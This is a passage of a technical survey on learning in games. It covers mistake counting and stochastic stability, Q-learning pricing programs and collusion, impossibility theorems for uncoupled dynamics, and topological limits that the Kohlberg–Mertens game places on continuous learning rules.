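The result of counting mistakes also depends on which mistakes are possible. Weidenholzer describes a criticism by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, who showed that adding a strictly dominated action can reverse the prediction. For example, hunters who meet at random could have a third action, sabotage, which earns the saboteur −180 against anyone and leaves a partner who hunts stag with −60 and a partner who hunts hare with −120. No one would sabotage deliberately. But if just one player at all-hare does so by mistake, the possibility of meeting the saboteur makes stag the best response for the other 19, and the whole group hunts stag two rounds later. Upsetting all-stag still takes five mistakes.

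### Attitudes to risk and pricing programs

Researchers still use mistake counting to predict the long-run behaviour of people and programs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that changing players' attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. For example, if the hunters like risk and maximise the average of e^u instead of their average payoff u, stag becomes the best response once about 36% of the others hunt it, rather than 75%. It then takes 14 mistakes to upset all-stag and only 7 to upset all-hare, so the group ends up hunting stag. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* studies populations with mixed attitudes to risk, which can have a third equilibrium where each group sticks to a different action.

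Researchers have also used the method to study whether pricing programs learn to collude. Many of these programs use Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run value of each price, usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. It then moves its estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just earned plus a discounted estimate of future profits. In simulations, competing programs often settle on prices above the competitive level.

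Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, study two programs that don't condition their prices on past prices. Without experiments, the programs always reach an absorbing state, and in some of these states both charge a high price forever. If the programs experiment at a constant rate and that rate is then taken to zero, only the state in which both charge the lowest price is stochastically stable. Both charging the lowest price is also the only strict equilibrium of the pricing game.

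With many absorbing states, we need a more general method than comparing two numbers of mistakes. The method is to take each absorbing state in turn as a destination and draw one arrow out of every other absorbing state, so that following the arrows always leads to the destination. Each arrow's weight is the number of mistakes it requires, and the stochastically stable states are the destinations with the lowest total weight. Xu and Zhao show that a single mistake can move the programs from any other absorbing state to one closer to the competitive state in a ranking they construct. With m absorbing states, the competitive state therefore has a total weight of m − 1. Any other destination needs an arrow out of the competitive state, which takes at least two mistakes, so its total weight is at least m.

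Xu and Zhao conclude that high prices in simulations result from too little experimentation, not from programs learning a strategy that sustains collusion. When they simulated programs that experimented at a small constant rate, the programs learned the competitive price if the discount factor (the weight on future profits) was below about 0.75. When experimentation fades, two programs can happen to return to the same high price at the same time and get stuck there.

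Real firms may also stop experimenting early. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that their budgets and information are limited, and shows that Q-learning with bounded experimentation can lock in high prices, whether or not those prices are an equilibrium. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies programs that never stop experimenting and measures collusion by the fraction of time they charge high prices. It finds that the stability of the equilibria predicts this fraction, so programs can keep returning to high prices without staying there permanently.

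When programs have richer strategies, the analysis can predict outcomes other than competitive pricing. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies the same arrow-counting method to programs in repeated games, where high prices can be part of an equilibrium. It shows that how programs explore affects which equilibrium they select, and derives conditions under which they select a collusive one.

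## A three-player game whose only pure equilibrium simple rules cannot reach

Occasional mistakes allow the stag hunters to reach either equilibrium, but also eventually make them leave it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) prove in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* that if players know only their own payoffs and respond only to the latest round, no learning rule can lead them to an equilibrium and keep them there in every game with a pure equilibrium. One of their counterexamples is a three-player game with a strict equilibrium that gives everyone the highest payoff in the game.

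### The game

Players 1, 2 and 3 each choose α, β or γ. If nobody chooses γ, each player wants to differ from the player before them, where player 3 comes before player 1. This part of the game is a version of Jordan's three-player matching pennies. Choosing γ pays well only if everyone does it:

| Players choosing γ | Each player choosing γ earns | Each player choosing α or β earns |
|---|---|---|
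| None | – | 4 for differing from the player before, 0 for matching |
| One | 1 | 3 if these two players differ, 2 if they match |
| Two | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 6 | – |

The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ, γ), because in every other outcome some player could earn more by switching actions. If nobody chooses γ, at least one player matches the player before and earns 0, since three players in a ring cannot all differ from their neighbours when they use only two actions. If one player chooses γ, that player earns 1 and could earn 4. If two players choose γ, the third could earn 6 by joining them.

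The equilibrium is strict, since a player who deviates alone earns 0 instead of 6. It is also robust to some uncertainty about what others will do, because γ is the best choice for any player who expects each of the others to choose it independently with a probability above 0.58. Under fictitious play, players who start with such beliefs would choose γ forever.

### Rules that use only the latest round

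A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's behaviour can depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone has done, but not on the other players' payoffs. It is stationary if it does not depend on the round number. It has 1-recall if it depends only on the actions in the latest round. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) calls such a rule "historyless". Choosing a best response to the other players' latest actions has all three properties. Fictitious play is uncoupled, but it uses the whole history.

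If all players choose the action that could earn them the most, they all choose γ in the first round and reach this game's equilibrium. This rule is uncoupled and stationary and has 1-recall, but it fails in other games. Suppose that, whatever anyone else does, player 2 instead earns 1 from β, player 3 earns 1 from α, and both earn nothing from their other actions. The only equilibrium is now (β, β, α), which gives player 1 a payoff of 4. But player 1's payoff function has not changed, so player 1 keeps choosing γ and earns 1.

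Hart and Mas-Colell therefore ask for a rule that works in every game with a pure equilibrium, meaning that, with probability 1, the players always play a pure equilibrium from some round on. The rule can use randomness and need not be rational in any sense.

### Why the players cannot reach the equilibrium

Suppose such a rule exists and has the three properties above. The first step is to show that players already choosing a best response must repeat their action.

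In any profile where one player, say player 1, is choosing a best response, we can change the other players' payoffs so that each earns 1 for their current action and 0 for any other. Their current actions are then dominant, and player 1's best response to them is unique, so the current profile is the only equilibrium of the new game. If player 1 had a positive probability of leaving it, the players could never settle there and the rule would fail in the new game. Player 1 must therefore stay with probability 1.

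Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Player 1 must therefore also repeat the action in the original game.

The second step is to trace what can happen from (α, β, α). Player 1 matches player 3 and earns 0, while players 2 and 3 are choosing best responses, so only player 1 can move:

| Profile | Payoffs | Who can move | Possible next profiles |
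|---|---|---|---|
| (α, β, α) | 0, 4, 4 | Player 1 | (α, β, α), (β, β, α), (γ, β, α) |
| (γ, β, α) | 1, 3, 3 | Player 1 | (α, β, α), (β, β, α), (γ, β, α) |
| (β, β, α) | 4, 0, 4 | Player 2 | (β, α, α), (β, β, α), (β, γ, α) |
| (β, γ, α) | 3, 1, 3 | Player 2 | (β, α, α), (β, β, α), (β, γ, α) |
| (β, α, α) | 4, 4, 0 | Player 3 | (β, α, α), (β, α, β), (β, α, γ) |

At (β, α, γ), the payoffs are 3, 3 and 1, and again only player 3 can move. At (β, α, β), player 1 earns 0, and the pattern repeats with α and β swapped. When one player chooses γ, the other two choose different actions and earn 3 each. If either of them switched to γ, that player's payoff would fall to 0, so neither does. No reachable profile therefore contains more than one γ, so the players never reach (γ, γ, γ).

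This result excludes only rules that succeed in every other game. If satisfied players sometimes experimented, they could escape, but they would also sometimes leave an equilibrium.

Of the 27 profiles, 12 belong to this trap. In another 14, all three players are dissatisfied. Suppose dissatisfied players choose each action with probability 1/3 and satisfied players repeat their action. From any of these 14, the next profile is equally likely to be any of the 27, so the players are 12 times as likely to enter the trap as to reach the equilibrium. From a uniformly random starting profile, they reach (γ, γ, γ) with probability 1/13 (about 8%). The trap is a closed class, and in it they earn about 2.6 per round on average instead of 6.

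The frequencies of play in the trap do not approach a mixed equilibrium either, because both of the game's mixed equilibria give positive probability to (α, α, α) and (β, β, β), which the players in the trap never choose. A single game is enough to disprove a universal guarantee, but it does not show how common such games are.

### Remembering two rounds

Remembering one more round is enough to solve the problem. Hart and Mas-Colell propose that players repeat their action if everyone did the same thing in the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise, they choose among all their actions with equal probability. A state of the process now consists of the last two profiles, and there are four kinds of state:

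| The last two profiles | What the players do | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The same, and an equilibrium | Everyone repeats | They stay forever |
| Different, with an equilibrium in the latest round | Everyone randomises | They repeat the equilibrium with probability 1/27 and then stay forever |
| Different, with no equilibrium in the latest round | Everyone randomises | They reach the equilibrium with probability 1/27 |
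| The same, but not an equilibrium | At least one player randomises | The profile changes with probability 2/3 or more |

From any state, the players therefore have a positive chance of settling at an equilibrium within three rounds. The chain is finite, so by the absorption criterion they eventually settle at one with probability 1. The same argument works for any finite game with a pure equilibrium.

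Suppose the players have just chosen (α, β, α) twice. Player 1 randomises and the others repeat their actions. If player 1 switches to β, the last two profiles differ, so all three players randomise in the next round, including players 1 and 3, who would have been content to keep their actions. All three can then choose γ at once.

The impossibility proof no longer works because players who are choosing a best response must keep their current action only if the profile has just been repeated. After a repetition, all players check their own payoffs at the same time. Any dissatisfied player may then break the repetition, and the search resumes. According to Hart and Mas-Colell, Aniol Llorente showed that one player needs to remember only one round if all the others remember two.

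The search is slow because the players must find the equilibrium by chance in two consecutive rounds. From (α, β, α), this takes about 775 rounds on average, roughly the square of the number of profiles.

### When one round is enough

In two-player games where each player always has a unique best response to the other's action, a rule with 1-recall can find a pure equilibrium whenever there is one. Under this rule, satisfied players repeat their action and dissatisfied players choose at random, as in the rule that usually failed with three players.

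This works because a dissatisfied Column can happen to choose an equilibrium action. If Row has not chosen the matching action, Row is then dissatisfied too, because that action is the only best response. Row can switch to it while Column repeats. With three players, one player's switch to γ does not make the other two dissatisfied, because they are still choosing best responses to each other.

This rule solves the four-action version of Shapley's game. Starting from any profile on the cycle that fictitious play can follow forever, the players reach (D, D) after 30 rounds on average.

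Ties can prevent this, as Hart and Mas-Colell's other example shows:

| | Column plays α | Column plays β | Column plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays α | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays β | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays γ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ), but it is not strict. If one player chooses γ, the other earns 1 from every action, so has no reason to move. If neither chooses γ, only one of them is dissatisfied. Therefore, under a 1-recall rule that works in other games, at most one player can move at a time, and play that starts elsewhere never reaches (γ, γ).

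### Mixed equilibria with longer recall

Many games have no pure equilibrium, so players have to find a mixed one. Hart and Mas-Colell extend repetition to blocks of K rounds. If the last 2K rounds consist of the same block played twice, each player checks whether their own frequencies in the block are nearly a best response to the others'. Players who pass repeat the block, and those who fail randomise. For a large enough K, each player's frequencies converge with probability 1 to those of an approximate equilibrium.

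In matching pennies, a block of two rounds could be (heads, heads) followed by (tails, tails). Both players show heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, but Row wins every round because their actions are perfectly correlated, as in the Fudenberg–Kreps game. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by having the players remember three blocks and sometimes delay their own sequence by a round, independently of one another. These delays shift the sequences relative to each other, and the joint frequencies come to match those of players who choose independently.

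Even so, no stationary uncoupled rule with finite recall can make the probabilities used in each round converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game. Suppose the players in matching pennies remember ten rounds. If both show heads with probability 1/2, they will both show heads ten times in a row in about one in a million sets of ten rounds. Row should keep mixing afterwards, because the run was a coincidence. But if Column's payoffs made heads a dominant action, Row would see the same ten rounds and should show heads every time. Row's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must respond the same way in both and fails in one of them.

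The players can overcome this if they have finite memory rather than finite recall. A player with finite memory can remember something that happened long ago, such as a successful test. Once a repeated block passes everyone's test, the players store its frequencies and use them as probabilities forever. Their probabilities then converge to an approximate equilibrium. Reaching an exact one in every game requires a rule that changes over time and uses an ever longer history.

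This kind of random search favours mixed equilibria. In a block of ten rounds, a player with two actions can use each five times in 252 different orders, but can use a given action every time in only one. The players may therefore settle on a mixed equilibrium that would be unstable under fictitious play.

Memory matters in quantum games for a similar reason. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) studies two players, Alice and Bob, who choose quantum states and receive physical copies of each other's states. Bob has a dominant strategy, and Alice's best response is a transformation of Bob's state that no device can perform on an unknown state. In one family of four games, any memoryless rule that keeps Alice at equilibrium in all four never changes her strategy. Two bits of memory solve the problem, because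 Alice can guess which of four known states Bob is using and test the guess on each new copy. If Bob's dominant strategy can be any pure state of a single qubit, no finite memory is enough.

### The theorem for continuous time

Three years before their paper on random rules, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, had proved a similar theorem for deterministic rules in continuous time. In their model, player i's strategy xᵢ changes at a rate that depends on everyone's current strategies, x, and on player i's own payoffs, uᵢ:

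dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

The result covers rules for which the function F is smooth and small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially. No such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses Jordan's game, in which each player earns 1 for differing from the next. Let xᵢ be the probability that player i shows heads, which is 1/2 for everyone at the equilibrium. Suppose x₁ is instead some y close to 1/2, while x₂ and x₃ remain 1/2. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, (y, 1/2, 1/2) would be the only equilibrium, so x₁ could not change at that point. As before, x₁ then cannot change there in the original game either.

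This means that near the equilibrium, a small change in player 1's own strategy does not directly affect how fast that strategy changes, and the same is true of the other players. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix of derivatives that governs small deviations. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero here. The equilibrium is stable in the required sense only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

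Under the replicator dynamics, for example, the eigenvalues are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i, so almost every small deviation eventually spirals outwards, growing like e^(t/4). By the theorem, no cleverer formula for the players' speeds can avoid this problem in every game.

With infinitely many actions, the same can happen even at a strict equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best response is the point twice as far from the centre as the other player's point, in the same direction. Further out, the best response also involves a rotation, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. If both players are at the same point near the centre and move towards their best responses, both move outwards. If each moves at a speed equal to the distance to their best response, their distance from the centre grows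 like e^t. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that any smooth uncoupled rule with the required stability in nearby games is unstable in this one.

Some uncoupled rules always lead to the set of correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate on a shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that some coordination has to come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. Uncoupled rules can also reach Nash equilibria in special classes such as zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's.

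### Searching for an equilibrium

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already found uncoupled rules that come close to equilibrium through random search. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they describe players who form a hypothesis about how their opponents behave and choose an almost optimal response to it. The players occasionally test the hypothesis against recent play and adopt a new one if it fails. They are close to equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε can be as small as desired, but they may leave it again.

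Foster and Young's later rule, from *Regret testing* (2006), is designed for two-player games and does not even require players to know that they have an opponent. The rule works as if each player drew actions from a hat of labelled tickets, with the mix of tickets setting the probability of each action. Occasionally a telephone call distracts the player, who then chooses an action completely at random. After a "day" of many rounds, the player compares the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff from each action during the calls. If some action did better than the hat by more than a small tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random. Otherwise, the player keeps the old one.

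At an approximate equilibrium, neither player has much to gain from another action, so they change hats only if their payoff estimates are badly wrong. The probability of such errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the day. Away from equilibrium, at least one player changes hats with probability above 1/2, and the new choice can be any hat. The players therefore reach an approximate equilibrium much faster than they leave one, so the stationary distribution concentrates on the approximate equilibria.

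Foster and Young's rule does not contradict the theorems of Hart and Mas-Colell, because a player's current hat holds memory that recent actions do not reveal, and players can occasionally leave equilibrium. The players can make the probability of being far from equilibrium go to zero by tightening the tolerance and lengthening the day over time.

These rules are hard to defend as descriptions of behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine call the behaviour in the hypothesis-testing model "artificial and poorly motivated", though they find regret testing more plausible. Foster and Young describe regret testing as a contribution to learning theory, not a literal model of how people behave. For two actions per player and ε = 0.1, the parameter values in their convergence proof make each day about 6.6 × 10^17 rounds long. Shorter days might be enough in practice, but the proof does not show this.

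Hart and Mas-Colell also distinguish search from adaptation. Their own rules require players to try actions that currently look bad. Even a mild restriction, such as never choosing the currently worst action, can prevent convergence. In Jordan's game each player has only two actions, so this restriction forces everyone to choose best responses, and play cycles.

Finding a pure equilibrium is even harder if players see only their own payoffs. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong cite Yakov Babichenko's theorem that no learning rule can guarantee that such players will reach a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one, although they can reach approximate equilibria.

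### How long the search must take

A game with 20 players and two actions each has about a million profiles. If only one is an equilibrium, the rule with two rounds of recall needs roughly a trillion rounds to find it and stay there. Another rule could be faster, but Hart and Mansour prove in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) that the time needed in the worst case always grows exponentially with the number of players.

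Their proof divides the players into two groups and gives each group a private list of favourable profiles. If the current profile is on a group's list, every member of that group earns 2. If not, two of the members play matching pennies, so one of them always wants to switch. A profile is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists.

To find an equilibrium or establish that there is none, the groups must determine whether their lists overlap. With n players and two actions each, there are 2^n profiles, and by a standard theorem the groups must exchange at least 2^n bits in the worst case. The players reveal only n bits per round through their actions, so they need at least 2^n/n rounds. This is about 52,000 rounds for 20 players and 27 billion for 40.

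Hart and Mansour also prove an exponential lower bound even for games where every sequence of improving moves eventually ends at an equilibrium, if players can have four or more actions. However, the communication needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players, so the difficulty comes from requiring a Nash equilibrium, not simply from the size of the game.

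The problem remains even if the players only need to reach an approximate equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed degree of approximation, any uncoupled rule needs exponentially many rounds in games with many players who each have two actions.

### Rules with auxiliary variables

The continuous-time theorem assumes that only a player's current strategy carries information from the past, so it does not apply to players who use auxiliary variables to extrapolate trends. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, investigate how much these variables can help.

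Toonsi and Shamma start from gradient play, in which players shift probability towards actions that pay more, at a rate proportional to the payoff difference. They prove that, in games whose payoffs come from pairwise interactions, for any isolated equilibrium in which everyone uses all their actions, adding suitable auxiliary variables makes players who start nearby converge to it. The rule is still uncoupled, and it also works in games with slightly different payoffs.

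However, no single linear rule of this kind works in every game. Toonsi and Shamma show that, for any such rule, multiplying player 1's payoffs in Jordan's game by some positive constant makes the equilibrium unstable, even though it doesn't change anyone's best responses. For example, players who measure trends exactly and extrapolate one unit of time ahead converge from nearby starting points in the original game, but not if player 1's payoffs are less than one eighth as large. Smaller payoffs make player 1 adjust more slowly, so the cycle takes longer and extrapolating one unit ahead is no longer enough.

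Stabilising an equilibrium can also require unreasonable behaviour. In the matching game, Toonsi and Shamma's rules can make the mixed equilibrium stable only if the auxiliary variables are themselves unstable. A player using such a rule might never settle on the best action, even if every action's payoff were constant.

In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) extend the positive result to general finite games and other learning rules, including the replicator dynamics. They also construct pairs of games for which no rule in a broad class can make the fully mixed equilibrium of both games stable. All these results concern players who start close to a mixed equilibrium, so they do not help players trapped among the 12 profiles reach (γ, γ, γ), which is already stable once the players are close to it.

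## A game whose equilibria form a loop, and the limits it sets on every continuous rule

Uncoupled rules fail in some games because players do not know one another's payoffs. Knowing every payoff is not always enough either. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, study a game in which no continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current strategies has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced the game in 1986:

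| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine pure profiles are equilibria, and they form a ring:

(A, A) – (A, C) – (B, C) – (B, B) – (C, B) – (C, A) – (A, A)

Neighbours in the ring differ in only one player's action, and that player earns the same from both actions. If Row plays A, for example, Column earns 1 from either A or C. Row's best response to any mixture of these two is still A, so all the profiles between (A, A) and (A, C) are equilibria. The same is true of the other five pairs of neighbours, so the equilibria form a closed path with six sides. The game has no other equilibria.

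Each player's mixed strategy consists of two independent probabilities, so this loop lies in a four-dimensional space. The space has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point without leaving the space.

### A disc and its rim

A rule is continuous if a small change in the starting profile causes only a small change in where the players are at any given later time. To see why continuity causes trouble, let a disc stand for the strategy space and its rim for the loop. If a continuous map from the disc to itself leaves every point of the rim where it is, it cannot send the whole disc into a thin ring next to the rim.

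The proof uses the images of circles around the centre as their radius shrinks from 1 to 0. The circle of radius 1 is the rim, which the map does not move, so its image goes around the centre once. The circle of radius 0 is a single point, so its image does not go around the centre at all. The image changes continuously with the radius, so the number of times it goes around the centre can change only if some image passes through the centre. The map must therefore send at least one point to the centre.

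The argument for the game is similar. The loop shrinks to a point if each equilibrium is mixed with the profile in which both players choose every action with probability 1/3, and the weight on that profile gradually rises to 1. Suppose the players follow the rule for a time T from each profile produced by this mixing. If equilibria do not move, the first image is the loop itself and the last is a single point. If every start led close to the loop by time T, the images would shrink the loop to a point inside a thin tube around it. This is impossible, just as a rubber band that runs all the way around the inside of a tyre cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tyre.

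So there is no single time by which all players are close to equilibrium. Each start might still converge at its own pace, as in an example from *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023). Every point (x, y) of a disc moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y², so points on the rim stand still and all others rise towards its upper half. But points just above the lower half of the rim start very slowly. A point that starts at x = 0 and y = −0.99991 has only reached the centre by time 5, and points that start lower on the same vertical line get there later.

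In this example every starting point leads to the rim, but the rim is not stable, because a slight inward push from its lower half sends a point across the disc. Small jumps along the rim could then bring the point back to the bottom, so every point of the disc is chain recurrent. Milionis and colleagues (2022) use chain recurrence as their notion of long-run behaviour, and prove that no continuous rule for the game has the loop as its set of chain recurrent points.

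Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, show that if there is no common deadline by which all paths settle near a set of steady states, the set cannot both be Lyapunov stable and attract every start. Suppose it does both. By stability, paths that come close enough to the set stay near it from then on. The path from each start comes that close at some time, and by continuity so do the paths from all starts in a small region around it at that same time. Finitely many such regions cover the whole space, so the latest of their times is a common deadline.

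Because the equilibria form a loop, a continuous rule that leaves them all fixed cannot bring every starting point close to the loop by a common time. Such a rule therefore cannot make the loop both Lyapunov stable and attracting from every start.

### Attractors and repellers

If the loop is stable, in the sense of being an attractor, then convergence to it cannot be global. The starting points from which the process does not converge to an attractor form its dual repeller, and Milionis and colleagues prove that the loop's dual repeller is not empty.

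The proof uses the Conley index. For an attractor, this index records the holes in a surrounding region that paths enter and never leave. All such regions around the same attractor have the same index. A thin tube around the loop has a hole through the middle. If the repeller were empty, the whole strategy space would be another such region, but it has no hole, so the repeller cannot be empty.

If each point in the disc moves outwards at speed r(1 − r), where r is its distance from the centre, the rim becomes asymptotically stable. A point that starts at r = 0.01 reaches r = 0.99 at about time 9.2, and only the centre never approaches the rim. A randomly chosen start would miss the centre with probability 1, so the theorem gives no reason to think that failure is common.

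The centre is a steady state that is not on the rim. Milionis and colleagues show that the game must have such a point too if the loop is an attractor and the rule can also run backwards in time. The repeller then contains a steady state that is not a Nash equilibrium. A reversible rule whose only steady states are the Nash equilibria therefore cannot have the loop as an attractor.

Demichelis and Ritzberger, in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, had already proved a similar restriction. If some rule in a broad class makes a connected set of equilibria asymptotically stable, the set's index must equal its Euler characteristic. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, describes the rules covered as ones that never move a player in a direction that lowers the player's payoff, and whose rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The index of a connected set of equilibria stays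 the same when payoffs change slightly, and the indices in any game add up to +1, so the loop, which contains all the equilibria, has index +1. The Euler characteristic of a closed path is the number of corners minus the number of sides, here 6 − 6 = 0, so no rule in the class can make the loop asymptotically stable.

According to *M Equilibrium* (2018), McLennan predicted from this mismatch that people playing the game would not settle into repeating any one equilibrium. This prediction goes further than the theorems. Under the replicator dynamics, if both players start with a positive probability of A, they converge to a single equilibrium on one of the two sides that meet at (A, A). A is never worse than B or C, so its probability never falls, and B dies out. The odds of A against C grow at a rate equal to the opponent's probability of C, so the probability of C must go to zero for at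 least one player.

The rest of the loop is unstable under the same rule. If the players are at (B, B) and each shifts a probability of 0.01 to A, they end up at (A, A), where each earns 1 instead of 0.

### What counts as convergence

Whether the loop makes convergence impossible depends on how much one asks for. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, distinguish several grades:

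| Grade | What the rule must do | Can a rule do this in every game? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Converge to a Nash equilibrium from every start | Yes |
| B | Satisfy A and have a Lyapunov function that falls whenever the players are not at equilibrium | Yes |
| A+ and B+ | Satisfy A or B and leave every equilibrium fixed | Yes |
| C | Satisfy B+ with a Lyapunov function that has the same value at all equilibria in a connected set | No |

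Grade A allows some odd behaviour, such as Hofbauer and Sandholm's clockwise motion around a circle, where the only steady state is not Lyapunov stable. Grade B excludes such behaviour and guarantees that at least some equilibria are Lyapunov stable.

A simple rule achieves B in any game. The players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium from wherever they are, and their distance from it is the Lyapunov function. The rule achieves B+ if their speed is proportional to the total amount they could gain by switching to best responses. This total is zero at every equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the players stand still exactly at the equilibria.

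Suppose (A, A) is the chosen equilibrium of the Kohlberg–Mertens game, and both players choose A with probability s and B otherwise. Each could gain 2s(1 − s) by always choosing A. In suitable units, s then increases at the rate s(1 − s), so players who start at s = 0.01 reach 0.99 at about time 9.2.

This path shows why the rule fails grade C. It runs from just beside (B, B) to (A, A), and both ends belong to the same loop, so a grade C function would have to take equal values at the two ends and also decrease along the whole path.

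No other rule can do better. The lowest value of a grade C function must occur at an equilibrium, since the function can still fall anywhere else, and it must therefore occur along the whole loop. Outside any thin tube around the loop, the function exceeds this minimum by at least some fixed amount. While it does, it falls at no less than some fixed rate, because the strategy space is closed and bounded. Every starting point would then reach the tube within the same fixed time, which the argument about shrinking loops rules out.

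Grade C is defensible as the condition for predicting that players will be somewhere on the loop and stay near it after small disturbances. But an economist who wants to know whether people will reach an equilibrium needs only A or B. Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original theorem, call the theorem's definition of convergence rather strong.

### Exact ties and approximate equilibria

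A second objection is that the game depends on exact ties. A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k pure best responses. The Kohlberg–Mertens game violates this condition because Column has two best responses to A and three to B. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and those games have an odd number of equilibria, all of them isolated points.

A tiny change can destroy the loop. Giving each player a bonus of 0.01 for choosing A makes A strictly better than B and C whatever the opponent does, so (A, A) becomes the only equilibrium. In *O'Neill's Theorem for Games*, Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2023) instead give Column a second copy of A and adjust the payoffs slightly. The only remaining equilibrium then corresponds to the one where Row mixes A and C equally and Column plays A. Other adjustments can leave exactly three equilibria.

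In nondegenerate games, moving straight to a chosen equilibrium satisfies even grade C, because each connected set of equilibria is a single point. Milionis and colleagues respond by considering approximate equilibria. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating. For small ε, these profiles form a thickened loop that still has a hole. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the calculations in their 2022 paper show that the hole remains at least until ε reaches 0.09, or 0.27 in the table's units. It closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12.

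The hole also remains after small changes in the payoffs. If the changes are much smaller than ε, the ε-equilibria of the new game still include the whole original loop and lie inside a slightly thicker version of it, so the loop still cannot shrink to a point without leaving them. The theorem covers all sufficiently small changes in the game's 18 payoffs, so a random draw of payoffs can produce a game it covers with positive probability.

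The extension requires the rule to leave every approximate equilibrium fixed. In the game with a bonus of 0.01 for A, if we allow errors of up to 0.1, two players at (B, B) must stay there, although each could gain 0.01 by switching to A. Players who respond to even the smallest gains would all move to (A, A). The extended theorem limits only rules that stop when the players are nearly satisfied.

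### Convergent rules that are too hard to follow

Moving straight to an equilibrium is a poor model of learning because the players have to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues make this precise with a condition called local tractability. A rule is locally tractable if, at any profile, the time needed to calculate its next step grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. This limits only the work in each round, so the number of rounds can still be enormous. Hart and Mansour's lower bounds for uncoupled rules apply to the number of rounds.

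The results refer to two complexity classes, P and PPAD. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PPAD contains the problems that one can efficiently convert into finding a Nash equilibrium. If P equalled PPAD, a fast method would exist for finding equilibria in every two-player game, which most researchers consider unlikely.

Biggar and colleagues prove that if the straight-line rule is locally tractable in all games, then P = PPAD. The direction of a single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium. In a two-player game, the position along this line depends on one number, and the equilibrium conditions are quadratic inequalities in that number. By solving these and sorting the solutions, you can find the equilibrium quickly, so calculating one step is about as hard as finding an equilibrium.

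Their second family of rules sends players to different equilibria depending on where they start. To construct such a rule, they number the equilibria in order along some line and cut the strategy space with a plane through each even-numbered one. Players on a cut move towards the equilibrium on it. Players between cuts move towards the odd-numbered equilibrium in their slice, with an adjustment near the cuts to keep the rule continuous. The population in the matching game behaves this way under the replicator dynamics. Its equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 1, the cut is at 1/2, and from either side of the cut the population moves towards the nearer end.

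If rules of this second kind were locally tractable, one could quickly test whether a game has a single equilibrium by choosing a random point, calculating the direction of motion and checking whether the line in that direction contains an equilibrium. With only one equilibrium there are no cuts, so the rule points straight at it from everywhere. With several, the adjustment makes the rule's direction miss them all from almost every point. But deciding whether a game has only one equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A fast random test would therefore imply NP = RP, so randomised algorithms could solve all those problems efficiently.

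A third result covers any rule with a Lyapunov function, provided that both are easy to calculate and the rule reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps. If such a rule existed, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem, in which one keeps making small improvements until no more are possible. Every problem in PPAD would then be a local search problem too, which is written PPAD = CLS. Researchers also consider this unlikely, although it is a weaker conclusion than P = PPAD because a local search can take exponentially many steps.

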